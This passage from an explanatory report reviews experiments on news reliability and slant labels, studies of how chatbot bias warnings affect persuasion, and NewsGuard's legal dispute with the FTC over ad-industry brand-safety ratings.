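| Reliability ratings only | None detected | None detected |

The buttons alone made people's news less one-sided, and 73 percent of those who got only the buttons followed or unfollowed at least one page. Adding slant ratings had no detectable further effect (p = 0.55). The reliability of people's news improved significantly only when they had both the buttons and the reliability ratings. By the end of the experiment, that group had added an average of 2.07 news pages, compared with 0.09 for people who got the same ratings without buttons.

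People could already follow or unfollow Facebook pages with very little effort, but most said they usually followed a news page because someone had shared a post from it or Facebook had suggested it. People given only the ratings still had to find a better page themselves, and hardly anyone made even that small effort. This may also help explain the result for NewsGuard's extension, which flagged poor sources without suggesting better ones.

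The slant fell mainly because people added outlets from the other side, not because they switched to centrist ones. For example, someone who follows two outlets with slants of −0.6 and −0.4 has an average of −0.5. If they add one at +0.5, the average becomes about −0.17, although every outlet they follow is still partisan. In the experiment, the share of pages from the opposite side was about six percentage points higher than the control group's 2 percent.

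Four weeks later, participants had unfollowed only 5 percent of the pages they had added, even though the researchers offered them the buttons again. Among participants who also let the researchers record their browsing, following a page because of the experiment raised the chance of visiting the outlet's website within a month by about 11 percentage points. This estimate is uncertain and covers only browsing on a computer.

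The sixth group got the buttons and reliability ratings, but the researchers first gave up their access to these participants' Facebook data and showed them how to confirm this. If people had been choosing reliable outlets only to impress the researchers, the improvement should have largely disappeared. When the researchers later got permission to see the data, they found that the improvement was only slightly smaller than before. But some participants dropped out, and under the most cautious assumptions about them, the improvement could be zero.

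The sample was 73 percent women, 56 percent Democrats and only 15 percent Republicans, so the results for Republicans are much less certain. Facebook is also an unusually good place to attach an action to a label, because one click affects what a person sees for months.

### Lean labels against reliability labels

The Facebook experiment allows a fair comparison of the two kinds of label because similar people saw them on the same page with the same buttons. Reliability ratings improved what people followed, but slant ratings didn't. Judging by the published figures, slant ratings could have reduced one-sidedness by at most about 0.014 more than the buttons alone, or a quarter of the buttons' own effect. Braghieri and colleagues did not test slant ratings without buttons, but they probably would not have worked better that way.

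The simplest explanation is that people already knew roughly where the outlets stood. The list of outlets also accounted for much of the change. By the researchers' calculation, picking the same number of pages at random would have closed 9 percent of the gap between the slant people had and the slant they said they wanted, compared with 11 percent for people who had slant ratings. For reliability, random picks would have closed 6 percent of the gap, compared with 11 percent for people who had reliability ratings.

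Slant ratings may have helped people a little to get the slant they wanted. The group that saw the ratings moved closest to its stated ideal, but the differences between the three groups with buttons were small compared with the uncertainty.

Nearly all participants wanted highly reliable news, but the more conservative they were, the further right they wanted it to lean. A reliability label therefore points almost everyone toward the same outlets, while a lean label can send people in opposite directions. If 50 readers use a lean label to find the other side and 50 use it to avoid the other side, the average effect is zero even though all 100 used it. An experiment on lean labels should report how many people moved each way, as well as the average.

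Lean labels help more when people can't easily see the slant themselves. In experiments by Epstein and colleagues, participants chose between politicians many of them hardly knew, using a ranking whose bias was easy to miss. Labels cut the ranking's influence by about two-thirds. By contrast, regular readers of the New York Times probably learn nothing new from a "Lean Left" label on it.

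## What bias warnings do to chatbot users

Chatbot users might learn more from a lean label than newspaper readers do, because many users have not yet formed a strong opinion of a chatbot's politics. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which people saw a lean label on a chatbot's answers, but they have tested warnings that a chatbot is biased, disclaimers about its training data and labels naming AI as the author of a text. All of these measures matter only if a chatbot's lean influences people.

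### How far an unlabeled lean moves people

A chatbot with a strong political lean can change its users' decisions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

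Only 54 percent of the people who got a slanted version recognized the slant, and the researchers found no sign that recognizing it reduced its influence. The groups compared were small, and the people who noticed the slant may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their decisions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that users who know about a lean will correct for it.

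Ordinary chatbots lean less than Fisher's did. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested what GPT-4o wrote without being told to take a side. According to *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968, then answered related political questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of the Wikipedia entries averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's summaries averaged 3.57.

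GPT-4o's summaries were factually accurate, so the difference came from framing and emphasis. The difference was small, and it shows a liberal lean in GPT-4o only if Wikipedia is politically neutral. The researchers also chose little-known events, because firm opinions are harder to change. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, told Dolan that such effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot.

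*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a later field experiment, found no clear sign that a chatbot's influence accumulates. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The experiment did not test labels.

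The covert arguments had little chance to work. Forty percent of the people assigned to get them never did, and the others mostly got a few sentences in a conversation about something else. A chatbot's ordinary lean probably matters more when the user raises a contested subject. Velez and colleagues came closer to this situation in a side experiment, where they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. People whose chatbot presented social media favorably ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favorable toward it than people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.10.

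Labels are therefore most useful in conversations that are about a contested question from the start. Such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 6 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

### A warning before a conversation with ChatGPT

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), people learned that a chatbot was biased against their party just before it tried to change their minds. The researchers first asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject:

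- The federal government should cut spending when it is short of money, as a household must.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because they shrink factories and send jobs abroad.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

All 2,144 participants agreed at least moderately with one or more of these claims. Each discussed one such claim over three rounds with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

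Before the conversation, a quarter of them saw a screen with no information about bias. A second group saw an undirected warning, which said that no AI system is perfectly neutral, but that ChatGPT's training data is diverse and companies work to reduce bias. A third group saw what the researchers call the light warning. It told Republicans that ChatGPT had learned from a large amount of left-leaning material and might favor progressive views, and told Democrats the reverse.

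The fourth group saw a heavy warning, which made the same point more firmly and added an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, based on real facts and photographs. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

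The researchers measured agreement with the claim before and after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | |
| Undirected warning | about 1.17 | about 2%, not significant |
| Light warning against own party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy warning against own party | 0.86 | 28% |

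The heavy warning also made complete changes of mind rarer. Among people who had agreed strongly with the claim, 34.4 percent of those who saw no warning ended up rejecting it or not agreeing with it at all, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the heavy warning. But the chatbot still moved people who saw this warning nearly three-quarters as far as people who saw none.

DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for the reason in the transcripts. People who distrust a chatbot might stop making an effort, dismiss its evidence or argue back. To tell these reactions apart, the researchers counted the words each person wrote and had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, choosing the more argumentative person and, separately, the more dismissive one. People who had seen the heavy warning wrote more and argued more, but they were not detectably more dismissive.

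A chatbot user who suspects bias can object and get a reply, while a newspaper reader can only discount the article or stop reading. A warning could therefore lead to a better conversation as well as a less persuasive one. But the heavy warning slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots and made them less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their own opinions in the future. The makers of lean labels hope for the opposite effect, with people seeking out other views.

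### Resisting a correction

In this experiment, people who resisted the chatbot were usually holding on to a claim that most economists consider wrong. The warnings led people to discount a source they had reason to think was slanted, as a maker of lean labels would hope, but this left them less well informed.

The researchers call all six claims misconceptions, but the term fits some better than others. Whether the government should cut spending when it is short of money is partly a question of values, which economists can't settle. GPT-4.1 also had to infer what the economists' consensus was. But whether tax cuts pay for themselves is a factual question, and a warning about political lean doesn't help a person answer it.

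The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the claim matched the usual position of the person's party, which suggests that people did not use them to correct for a particular slant. For example, a Republican who believes in rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then see it argue against rent control. Because rent control is mostly a left-wing cause, ChatGPT's supposed bias can't explain that argument, and someone correcting for a left lean would find it more convincing than usual. People seem instead to have taken the warning as a reason to resist whatever ChatGPT told them.

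The same resistance would be useful against a chatbot that was wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison can't show whether a warning helps people tell good arguments from bad ones, because their chatbot always argued for the economists' position. An experiment could test this by having the chatbot defend a true claim to half the participants and a false one to the rest. A good label would reduce persuasion much more for the false claim, while a label that reduced it equally for both would just make people harder to persuade.

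The heavy warning was also a partisan attack, which a rater's label would not be. The attack probably wasn't essential, because the light warning had nearly as large an effect without a photograph or any mention of Altman. But even the light warning was a full paragraph on its own screen, and it gave people a reason to believe it by describing one-sided training data. Users could more easily miss or doubt the words "Lean Left" beside an answer.

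Another, perhaps more important, difference from a real label is that Republicans and Democrats each read that the same model was biased against them. A real label would be the same for everyone, so Republicans who saw "Lean Left" would learn that the chatbot favored the other side, and Democrats would learn that it favored theirs. Nobody in the experiment was told that ChatGPT favored their own party, so the effect of that message is unknown.

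Suppose the label had no effect on Democrats and affected Republicans as the light warning did. A correction that would have moved everyone by 1.20 points without the label would then move Democrats by 1.20 and Republicans by 0.93. The gap would be larger if Democrats trusted the chatbot more because it seemed to share their views. An accurate label of the chatbot's lean could therefore leave the two parties further apart on the facts, even when the chatbot was right.

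### Labels that people believe and ignore

People can also fully believe a label without being influenced by it. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message GPT-4o had written supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

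The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Ninety-two percent of the people who saw a label believed it, but the AI label made no detectable difference to how much the messages persuaded them. The estimated difference from no label was 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have reduced persuasion by only about 18 percent, less than either estimate for the partisan warnings. The label's wording may have made the messages more persuasive, since "expert AI model" is close to a recommendation.

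A less flattering disclaimer also had little effect. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people in Germany a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem very slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's general attitude toward chatbots influenced all three ratings far more than the disclaimer did.

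Fifty-five percent of the participants failed a question on what they had been told about the data sources, so many may not have absorbed the disclaimer. But it had no significant effect on those who answered correctly either. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may have been too generic. The participants were also reading someone else's conversation on a subject most of them cared little about, and the researchers measured trust rather than changes of opinion.

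In a second experiment with 1,059 Germans, the same sunscreen information came from either the chatbot or a human scientist. People rated the scientist 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. The source evidently affected these ratings, but that doesn't necessarily mean it affects persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message are a poor predictor of how much it changes their minds.

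AI labels reduce belief in some kinds of content. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on social media posts with AI-generated images lowered people's belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An image that looks like a photograph is evidence that something happened, but it loses that value when people learn that AI made it. Learning that AI wrote an argument for paying student-athletes doesn't give people the same reason to reject the argument.

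The results for text are mixed. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which found that AI and human sources were about equally effective at changing attitudes and behavior, but that AI was less effective at changing intentions. AI authorship may therefore make messages slightly less persuasive in some settings, but there is little evidence of this for political messages.

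### Direction or motive

In these results, a warning appears to work only when it names a direction. Direction might matter because users who hear that a chatbot leans left know which arguments to question. If they hear only that it "may be biased", they can't tell whether its case for a higher minimum wage is too strong or too weak, so they have no reason to adjust either way. Naming the opposing party also brings in partisan loyalty, and the transcripts suggest that people responded by arguing.

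A warning can work without saying which side the chatbot favors. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to shift their opinion, usually away from the side they started on. They discussed housing policy in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions in the second, on topics such as the death penalty or gun background checks. Some participants first read a general warning that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasize one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side the chatbot would argue for.

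Adding the direction of the bias to the warning made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.23 points out of 100, and the version with the direction reduced it by 3.50. The uncertainty around both figures was large, so stating the direction could still have an effect. But the general warning clearly had a much larger effect than the warning without a direction that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested.

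The headline figure makes the size of the effect look more certain than it is. Orchinik and Rand got 48 percent by averaging the percentage reductions from both experiments. When they averaged the reductions in points, they got 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people who saw no warning had moved on average. A reduction of a quarter would be similar to the effect of the partisan warnings. The two averages probably differ because they weight the experiments differently.

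In their general warning, Orchinik and Rand suggested a motive by telling people that the chatbot might be trying to manipulate them. DiGiuseppe and Robison wrote their undirected warning as a balanced notice with no mention of motive, so it reassured people about as much as it alarmed them. The table sorts the warnings and labels by their message.

| Warning or label | Names a direction | Suggests a motive | Effect on persuasion |
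|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert AI model" (Gallegos and colleagues) | No | No | None detected |
| Undirected (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | No | No | None detected |
| Light (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Yes | No | 23% less |
| Heavy (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Yes | Yes | 28% less |
| General (Orchinik and Rand) | No | Yes | 46% less |
| General plus direction (Orchinik and Rand) | Yes | Yes | Similar to the general warning |

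On this evidence, a warning needs to state either the direction of the bias or a motive for it, and stating both may add little. The percentages come from different subjects, chatbots and ways of averaging, so they don't show that stating a motive works better than stating a direction.

Warning users that a chatbot favors the other party, or that someone may have instructed it to manipulate them, may work by removing an advantage that chatbots start with. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people resisted opposing views less when a chatbot expressed those views, because people saw it as less biased than a person and less intent on persuading them. The undirected warning leaves that impression largely intact because it describes companies working to make their models neutral.

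A rater could rarely use the warning about motive honestly. It was true in the experiments because the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people, but most chatbot answers involve no such instruction. A lean can arise in training without anyone intending it. A rater who has tested a model can report which way it leans, but usually not why, so an honest lean label would most resemble the light warning.

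Motive warnings may damage trust less, however. Orchinik and Rand's warnings had no significant effect on trust in generative AI, whereas the heavy partisan warning reduced it slightly. People may find it easier to accept that someone can misuse a chatbot than that the chatbot itself favors the other political side.

### Testing an actual label

All the effective warnings came just before the conversation. A per-model rating could appear at the same point, but a per-answer label would come after the answer, when the user may already have accepted its argument.

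Recognizing a chatbot's bias during a conversation does not seem to protect people much from it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who had the openly persuasive conversation rated the chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than people who had chatted about autumn, but the persuasive conversation still moved them by 21 points. This fits Fisher's result, though neither experiment compared a label shown before an answer with the same label shown after it.

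Repetition could also weaken a label's effect. People in the warning experiments read one warning and then had one conversation, while a regular user might see "Lean Left" above the chat window hundreds of times a year. NewsGuard's labels had less effect in everyday browsing than in a survey, and the same could be true of a lean label. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues built would be a good way to test this, since its users talked to it for three months and the researchers could change what appeared on the screen.

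Such a test should show every participant the same accurate label, so that some learn the chatbot leans their way, and should report results separately for each party. It should also include a label that states an argument the answer left out, because all the warnings tested so far only gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot. That kind of label might work even after people have read the answer.

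## Distrust of news raters and the fight over NewsGuard

In the chatbot experiments, participants had no history with the researchers who wrote the warnings. A label on a real chatbot would come from a named rater. Many Americans doubt that such raters are fair, and NewsGuard has been fighting the federal government over its ratings since 2025.

### Who distrusts fact-checkers

In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70 percent of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favor one side, compared with 47 percent of independents and 29 percent of Democrats. The survey is old, and the question was about fact-checkers, who assess individual claims, rather than companies that rate whole outlets. But people who think fact-checkers are biased will probably distrust NewsGuard too, since it lowers an outlet's score for publishing false claims.

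Fact-checkers' warning labels still work on people who distrust fact-checkers, but less well. In a 2024 paper, Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw warnings on most of the false posts. On average, the warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.7 percent. Among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 percent.

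People who distrust fact-checkers may have responded to the warnings because the warnings were correct. A warning on a far-fetched story may lead them to look at the story again and find their own reasons to doubt it. Gallup's 2018 experiment with NewsGuard's labels, where every red label was on a false headline, also found an effect on Republicans.

A lean label gives a distrustful reader less to check. Whether the pope endorsed a candidate doesn't depend on the fact-checker, but whether an outlet is "Lean Left" depends on where the rater puts the center. Suppose a conservative believes that AllSides puts the center 2 points too far left on its scale from −6 to +6. This reader will interpret a score of 0, labeled Center, as −2, or Lean Left, and a score of +1.5, labeled Lean Right, as −0.5, which is close to neutral. The reader learns something from both labels, but not what AllSides meant.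 An experiment like Martel and Rand's, with lean labels in place of warnings, could test how often people adjust ratings this way.

### The charge that raters favor the left

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, has published studies contending that NewsGuard is more likely to give high ratings to liberal outlets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). For a 2021 study, the group sorted outlets by their ratings from AllSides, another news rater, and averaged their NewsGuard scores. Outlets on the left averaged 93 out of 100, and those on the right averaged 66.

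Republican officials have made the same charge. In December 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. A month earlier, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission had accused the company of belonging to a "censorship cartel". President Trump later chose both men to chair their agencies.

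The conservative broadcaster Newsmax has campaigned against NewsGuard since 2022. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the FTC, suggests a commercial motive. Newsmax has a lower rating than Fox News, National Review and the Washington Times, which compete with it for advertisers. That may explain why Newsmax cares so much about the ratings, but it doesn't show whether they are fair.

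NewsGuard replies that it applies the same nonpolitical criteria to every outlet. It points out that some conservative outlets score higher than liberal ones, including Fox News over MSNBC, the Washington Examiner over the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller over the Daily Kos.

NewsGuard also has critics on the left. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued it for defamation in 2023. A federal court dismissed the case in 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. Two advocacy groups accused NewsGuard of opposite biases within a few months of each other, one in a report alleging bias against conservatives and the other alleging bias toward them. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a rating is fair.

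AllSides and Ad Fontes can answer accusations of bias by pointing to their politically balanced panels. NewsGuard has no such panels, so its defense depends on its criteria and on whether its journalists apply them evenly.

### What a gap in average scores can prove

The 27-point gap between the two groups' scores might exist because NewsGuard treated conservative outlets more harshly or because those outlets met its criteria less often. The gap also depends on which outlets are on the list.

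Suppose a fair rater gives every large, well-staffed outlet 90 points and every small partisan site 50. A list of 20 left-leaning outlets with 16 large ones and four small ones would average 82, while a list of 20 right-leaning outlets with eight large ones and 12 small ones would average 66. The averages differ by 16 points even though the rater treated equivalent outlets identically. A similar difference in the mix of outlets probably affects the real comparison, because AllSides places the news pages of large papers such as the New York Times on the left.

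A critic could reply that the criteria themselves favor traditional newspapers. An old newspaper typically already has a corrections page and a separate opinion section, but a small site that openly mixes reporting with commentary will lose points. NewsGuard could apply such rules evenly and still put many conservative outlets at a disadvantage. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the rules measure reliability or only resemblance to a newspaper.

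NewsGuard's three pairs are weak evidence too. The company chose them, and they show only that it doesn't always rate the liberal outlet higher. Even with averages of 93 and 66, it would be easy to find three pairs in which the conservative outlet scores higher.

We would learn more by breaking the gap down by criterion. Anyone can check whether a site discloses its owners, labels its advertising, names its managers and writers, and publishes corrections. Together these criteria are worth 37.5 points, so they could in principle produce the whole gap. If they did, it would be hard to blame the analysts' politics. The critics would have a better case if the gap came from the 40 points for avoiding false content and presenting information responsibly, because analysts must decide which articles to examine and how serious a mistake is. NewsGuard's Nutrition Labels show which criteria each site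 passed, so a subscriber could calculate this breakdown.

The best test would have liberal and conservative journalists separately score the same sites, using articles without names where possible. Gallup's 2020 NewsLens experiment came close, although its users rated trust or quality by their own standards. Liberal outlets still scored slightly higher when names were hidden and the two parties were weighted equally. This suggests that a difference in perceived quality can persist in a balanced, blind test, but the experiment covered only 11 outlets and can't justify a 27-point gap on a different scale.

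### How raters earn money

NewsGuard sells readers subscriptions to its browser extension and newsletter, and it licenses its ratings and a database of false claims to companies. Each source of income gives someone a way to pressure NewsGuard.

Of the groups that might fund a rater, subscribers are the hardest for a government to pressure, because there are many of them and each pays little. But subscribers can have their own politics, and a rater whose subscribers were mostly liberals could lose money by giving a low rating to a newspaper they liked.

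Advertisers buy ratings because they can't inspect the sites where their ads appear. Software places most online ads, and the average automated campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026). NewsGuard found that in 2019 the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a site the Russian government controls. Advertisers can avoid such placements, a practice the industry calls "brand safety", by excluding sites with low scores or by buying ads only on an approved list.

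A site with a red shield might lose a few readers, but a site on an exclusion list can lose advertising across thousands of campaigns. This use of the ratings also makes the rater dependent on a few large ad buyers. Until late 2025, six companies handled about half of US media buying, so a regulator that restricted those six could close much of the market to the rater. Publicis, one of the six, was also an early investor in NewsGuard, which gives critics another reason to question NewsGuard's independence from the advertising industry.

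Technology companies are a third source of income for NewsGuard, whose ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. These customers are also few and vulnerable to political pressure. Carr sent his "censorship cartel" letter to the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. Senator Ted Cruz pressed Microsoft to renounce its support for NewsGuard, and in February 2025 his committee announced that Microsoft had done so. Income from AI companies would also create a conflict of interest, since NewsGuard tests how often their chatbots repeat false claims.

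Charging for ratings may affect a rater's legal protections. NewsGuard argued that a journalist's privilege protects its internal discussions from the FTC. Ferguson replied in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that NewsGuard licenses its ratings to paying customers rather than giving them to the public. That argument isn't very convincing on its own, since many newspapers also put their articles behind a paywall. His stronger point was that NewsGuard had not listed the specific documents it wanted to protect.

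### The demand for records

On May 20, 2025, the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts and covered material from the company's whole history since 2018, including all documents about its ratings, its communications with customers, the customers' identities and its financial reports.

According to Ferguson, the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had illegally agreed to use lists of "unsafe" publishers to coordinate where they placed ads. NewsGuard was one of 17 organizations with demands still outstanding. The FTC also sent demands to advertising agencies, trade associations and advocacy groups.

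NewsGuard gave the FTC 41,183 pages. On January 15, 2026, FTC staff told the company it had satisfied all but five parts of the demand. They also narrowed four of those five and no longer wanted the names of individual subscribers. NewsGuard saw little improvement, because the staff still wanted to know who its business customers were, see its communications with them, and learn how it had developed its method. The next day, NewsGuard asked the commission to cancel the demand, and the commission refused in March.

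### The Omnicom condition

Meanwhile, the FTC was reviewing a merger between two of the largest advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. In June 2025, it proposed approving the merger on the condition that the new company make no agreements to direct advertising based on publishers' "political or ideological viewpoints".

This draft probably would not have covered NewsGuard, because the company doesn't score sites on their politics. Newsmax complained about this gap in a 14-page letter that named NewsGuard more than a dozen times. The final order, issued on September 26, expanded the definition of political viewpoints to include opinions on whether news reports are true and whether a publisher follows journalistic standards, which is close to what NewsGuard rates.

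Ferguson said several public comments had persuaded the commission that the draft was too weak. He noted that the order doesn't name NewsGuard and applies to every company offering a similar service. NewsGuard countered that the only comments asking for a stronger order came from Newsmax and Newsmax-funded groups. But Ferguson also cited a comment from GB News, a British broadcaster, so support seems to have been somewhat wider than NewsGuard suggested.

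The order soon affected customers it didn't cover. One long-standing client that worked with Omnicom and Interpublic told NewsGuard it wouldn't renew its contract, citing "recent developments". *A First Amendment Win*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the merger condition a government-made "speech blacklist".

### NewsGuard's free-speech argument

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on February 6, 2026. It argued that rating news is a form of journalism protected by the First Amendment, and that the government was punishing the company because Ferguson disliked its opinions.

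NewsGuard denies any bias but argues that the government could not punish it even if its ratings were biased, just as it could not punish a newspaper for a biased editorial. The company relies on two Supreme Court decisions from 2024. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the court wrote that the government may not try to "un-bias" private speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, it held that officials may not use their regulatory power to make private companies suppress speech the officials dislike. NewsGuard and R Street both think the Omnicom condition does this by making an advertising company stop using the ratings.

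To win on retaliation, NewsGuard has to prove three things. Its main arguments and Ferguson's replies in his March order were as follows.

| What NewsGuard must prove | NewsGuard's argument | Ferguson's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The First Amendment protects its work | Ratings are journalism | He assumed this for the sake of argument |
| The FTC's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking | The demand was costly and could expose customers | Every such demand is costly, and NewsGuard had not changed what it published |
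| The FTC acted because of the speech | Ferguson's remarks, the timing, the size of the demand and the Omnicom order | Many others got demands, and NewsGuard named no particular article that led to its own |

By January 2026, legal work related to the demand had cost NewsGuard the equivalent of more than 28 percent of its revenue from advertising services. Its total revenue is larger because it also includes readers' subscriptions.

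Ferguson's reply about other recipients is partly reasonable, because an agency investigating an industry would want records from many companies. But sending 17 demands doesn't rule out retaliation, since he might have wanted to punish several of the recipients for similar reasons. NewsGuard's best evidence is his November 2024 post on X, where he wrote that the company had led advertising boycotts to "censor the speech of conservative and independent media". He calls this a statement about antitrust priorities. The post can be read that way because he mentioned collusion, but he also named the speech he wanted to protect and the rater he blamed.

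### The FTC's collusion argument

Antitrust law lets a business refuse to deal with someone, but it restricts agreements among competitors to refuse together. If one advertising agency decides on its own to avoid a website, the website can look for ads through another. If all the large agencies agree to avoid it, the website has few other agencies to turn to, and advertisers can't choose an agency with a different policy.

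In its *Complaint* (2026), filed against the agency Havas in June, the FTC claims that this is what happened. It says the six largest agencies should have competed to offer better and cheaper brand-safety tools, but instead worked through two industry groups from 2018 to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", and sites that carried "misinformation" fell below it. The six handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion spent through US media buyers in 2023, or 52 percent. The FTC argues that advertisers lost the benefits of competition and many conservative publishers lost revenue.

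Some quotations in the complaint support the idea that the agencies coordinated. An executive at one trade association said that on safety, "media agencies have to put competition aside." One industry group joked that the first rule of its discussions, as in *Fight Club*, was not to talk about them.

NewsGuard's role is less clear. The FTC describes it as one of several groups that encouraged advertisers to avoid sites with misinformation, and notes that it sells lists of untrustworthy sites for this purpose. Ferguson also cites a House committee's report that an advertising group recommended NewsGuard to its members. But selling the same list to several competitors doesn't prove that they agreed to use it. The FTC didn't name NewsGuard as a defendant or a co-conspirator in the Havas case, and NewsGuard says its share of the brand-safety market is below 0.1 percent. If that figure is right,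 the agencies can't have relied on its ratings for much of their work.

No court has tested the evidence of collusion at trial. On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and settled with them the same day. The FTC later reported that a court had approved all three agreements. According to UPI, the companies didn't admit wrongdoing. Havas accepted a similar order at the end of June, and the FTC said this completed its orders against the six agencies.

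### What the agencies may still do

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP's media-buying agency from agreeing with competitors to limit business with publishers over their news or political commentary. It also bars WPP, even when acting alone, from using ratings of "misinformation", "bias" or compliance with an outside organization's journalistic standards to decide where clients' ads go.

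WPP may still exclude sites with low NewsGuard scores for a client, such as a car company, that expressly tells it to. But it may not offer that client's list to another client, or apply such a list to everyone by default. The order lasts ten years and applies only in the United States. WPP must report each year how many times publishers appear on clients' lists that are based on political ideology.

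The first restriction follows from the collusion argument. The second goes further. An agency that chose NewsGuard on its own, while a rival chose something else, would be competing on brand safety, which the FTC says it wants. The FTC can answer that it needs a broader rule because agencies with a history of coordination could easily drift back to a shared list. But the rule singles out lists based on opinions about news and leaves agencies free to share, for example, a vendor's list of slow-loading sites.

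Because the order includes the word "bias," it would also seem to cover an agency that used AllSides or Ad Fontes ratings to keep ads off strongly partisan sites, even if the agency treated left and right equally. A company that rates political lean and hopes to support itself with advertising money would need clients to ask for its ratings by name.

### What the courts have decided

The FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records the day after the April settlements, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC told the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind the demand. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its position worse, because three more ad agencies now faced the same restrictions as Omnicom. Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, said in MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For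 Information From NewsGuard* that the company would keep challenging the Omnicom condition.

NewsGuard had asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the FTC from enforcing the demand and the merger condition during the lawsuit. Judge Dabney Friedrich of the federal district court in Washington denied the request soon after the withdrawal. A lawyer for NewsGuard told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge found the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later victory could not repair. Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* reported that she had expressed doubts about such harm at an earlier hearing.

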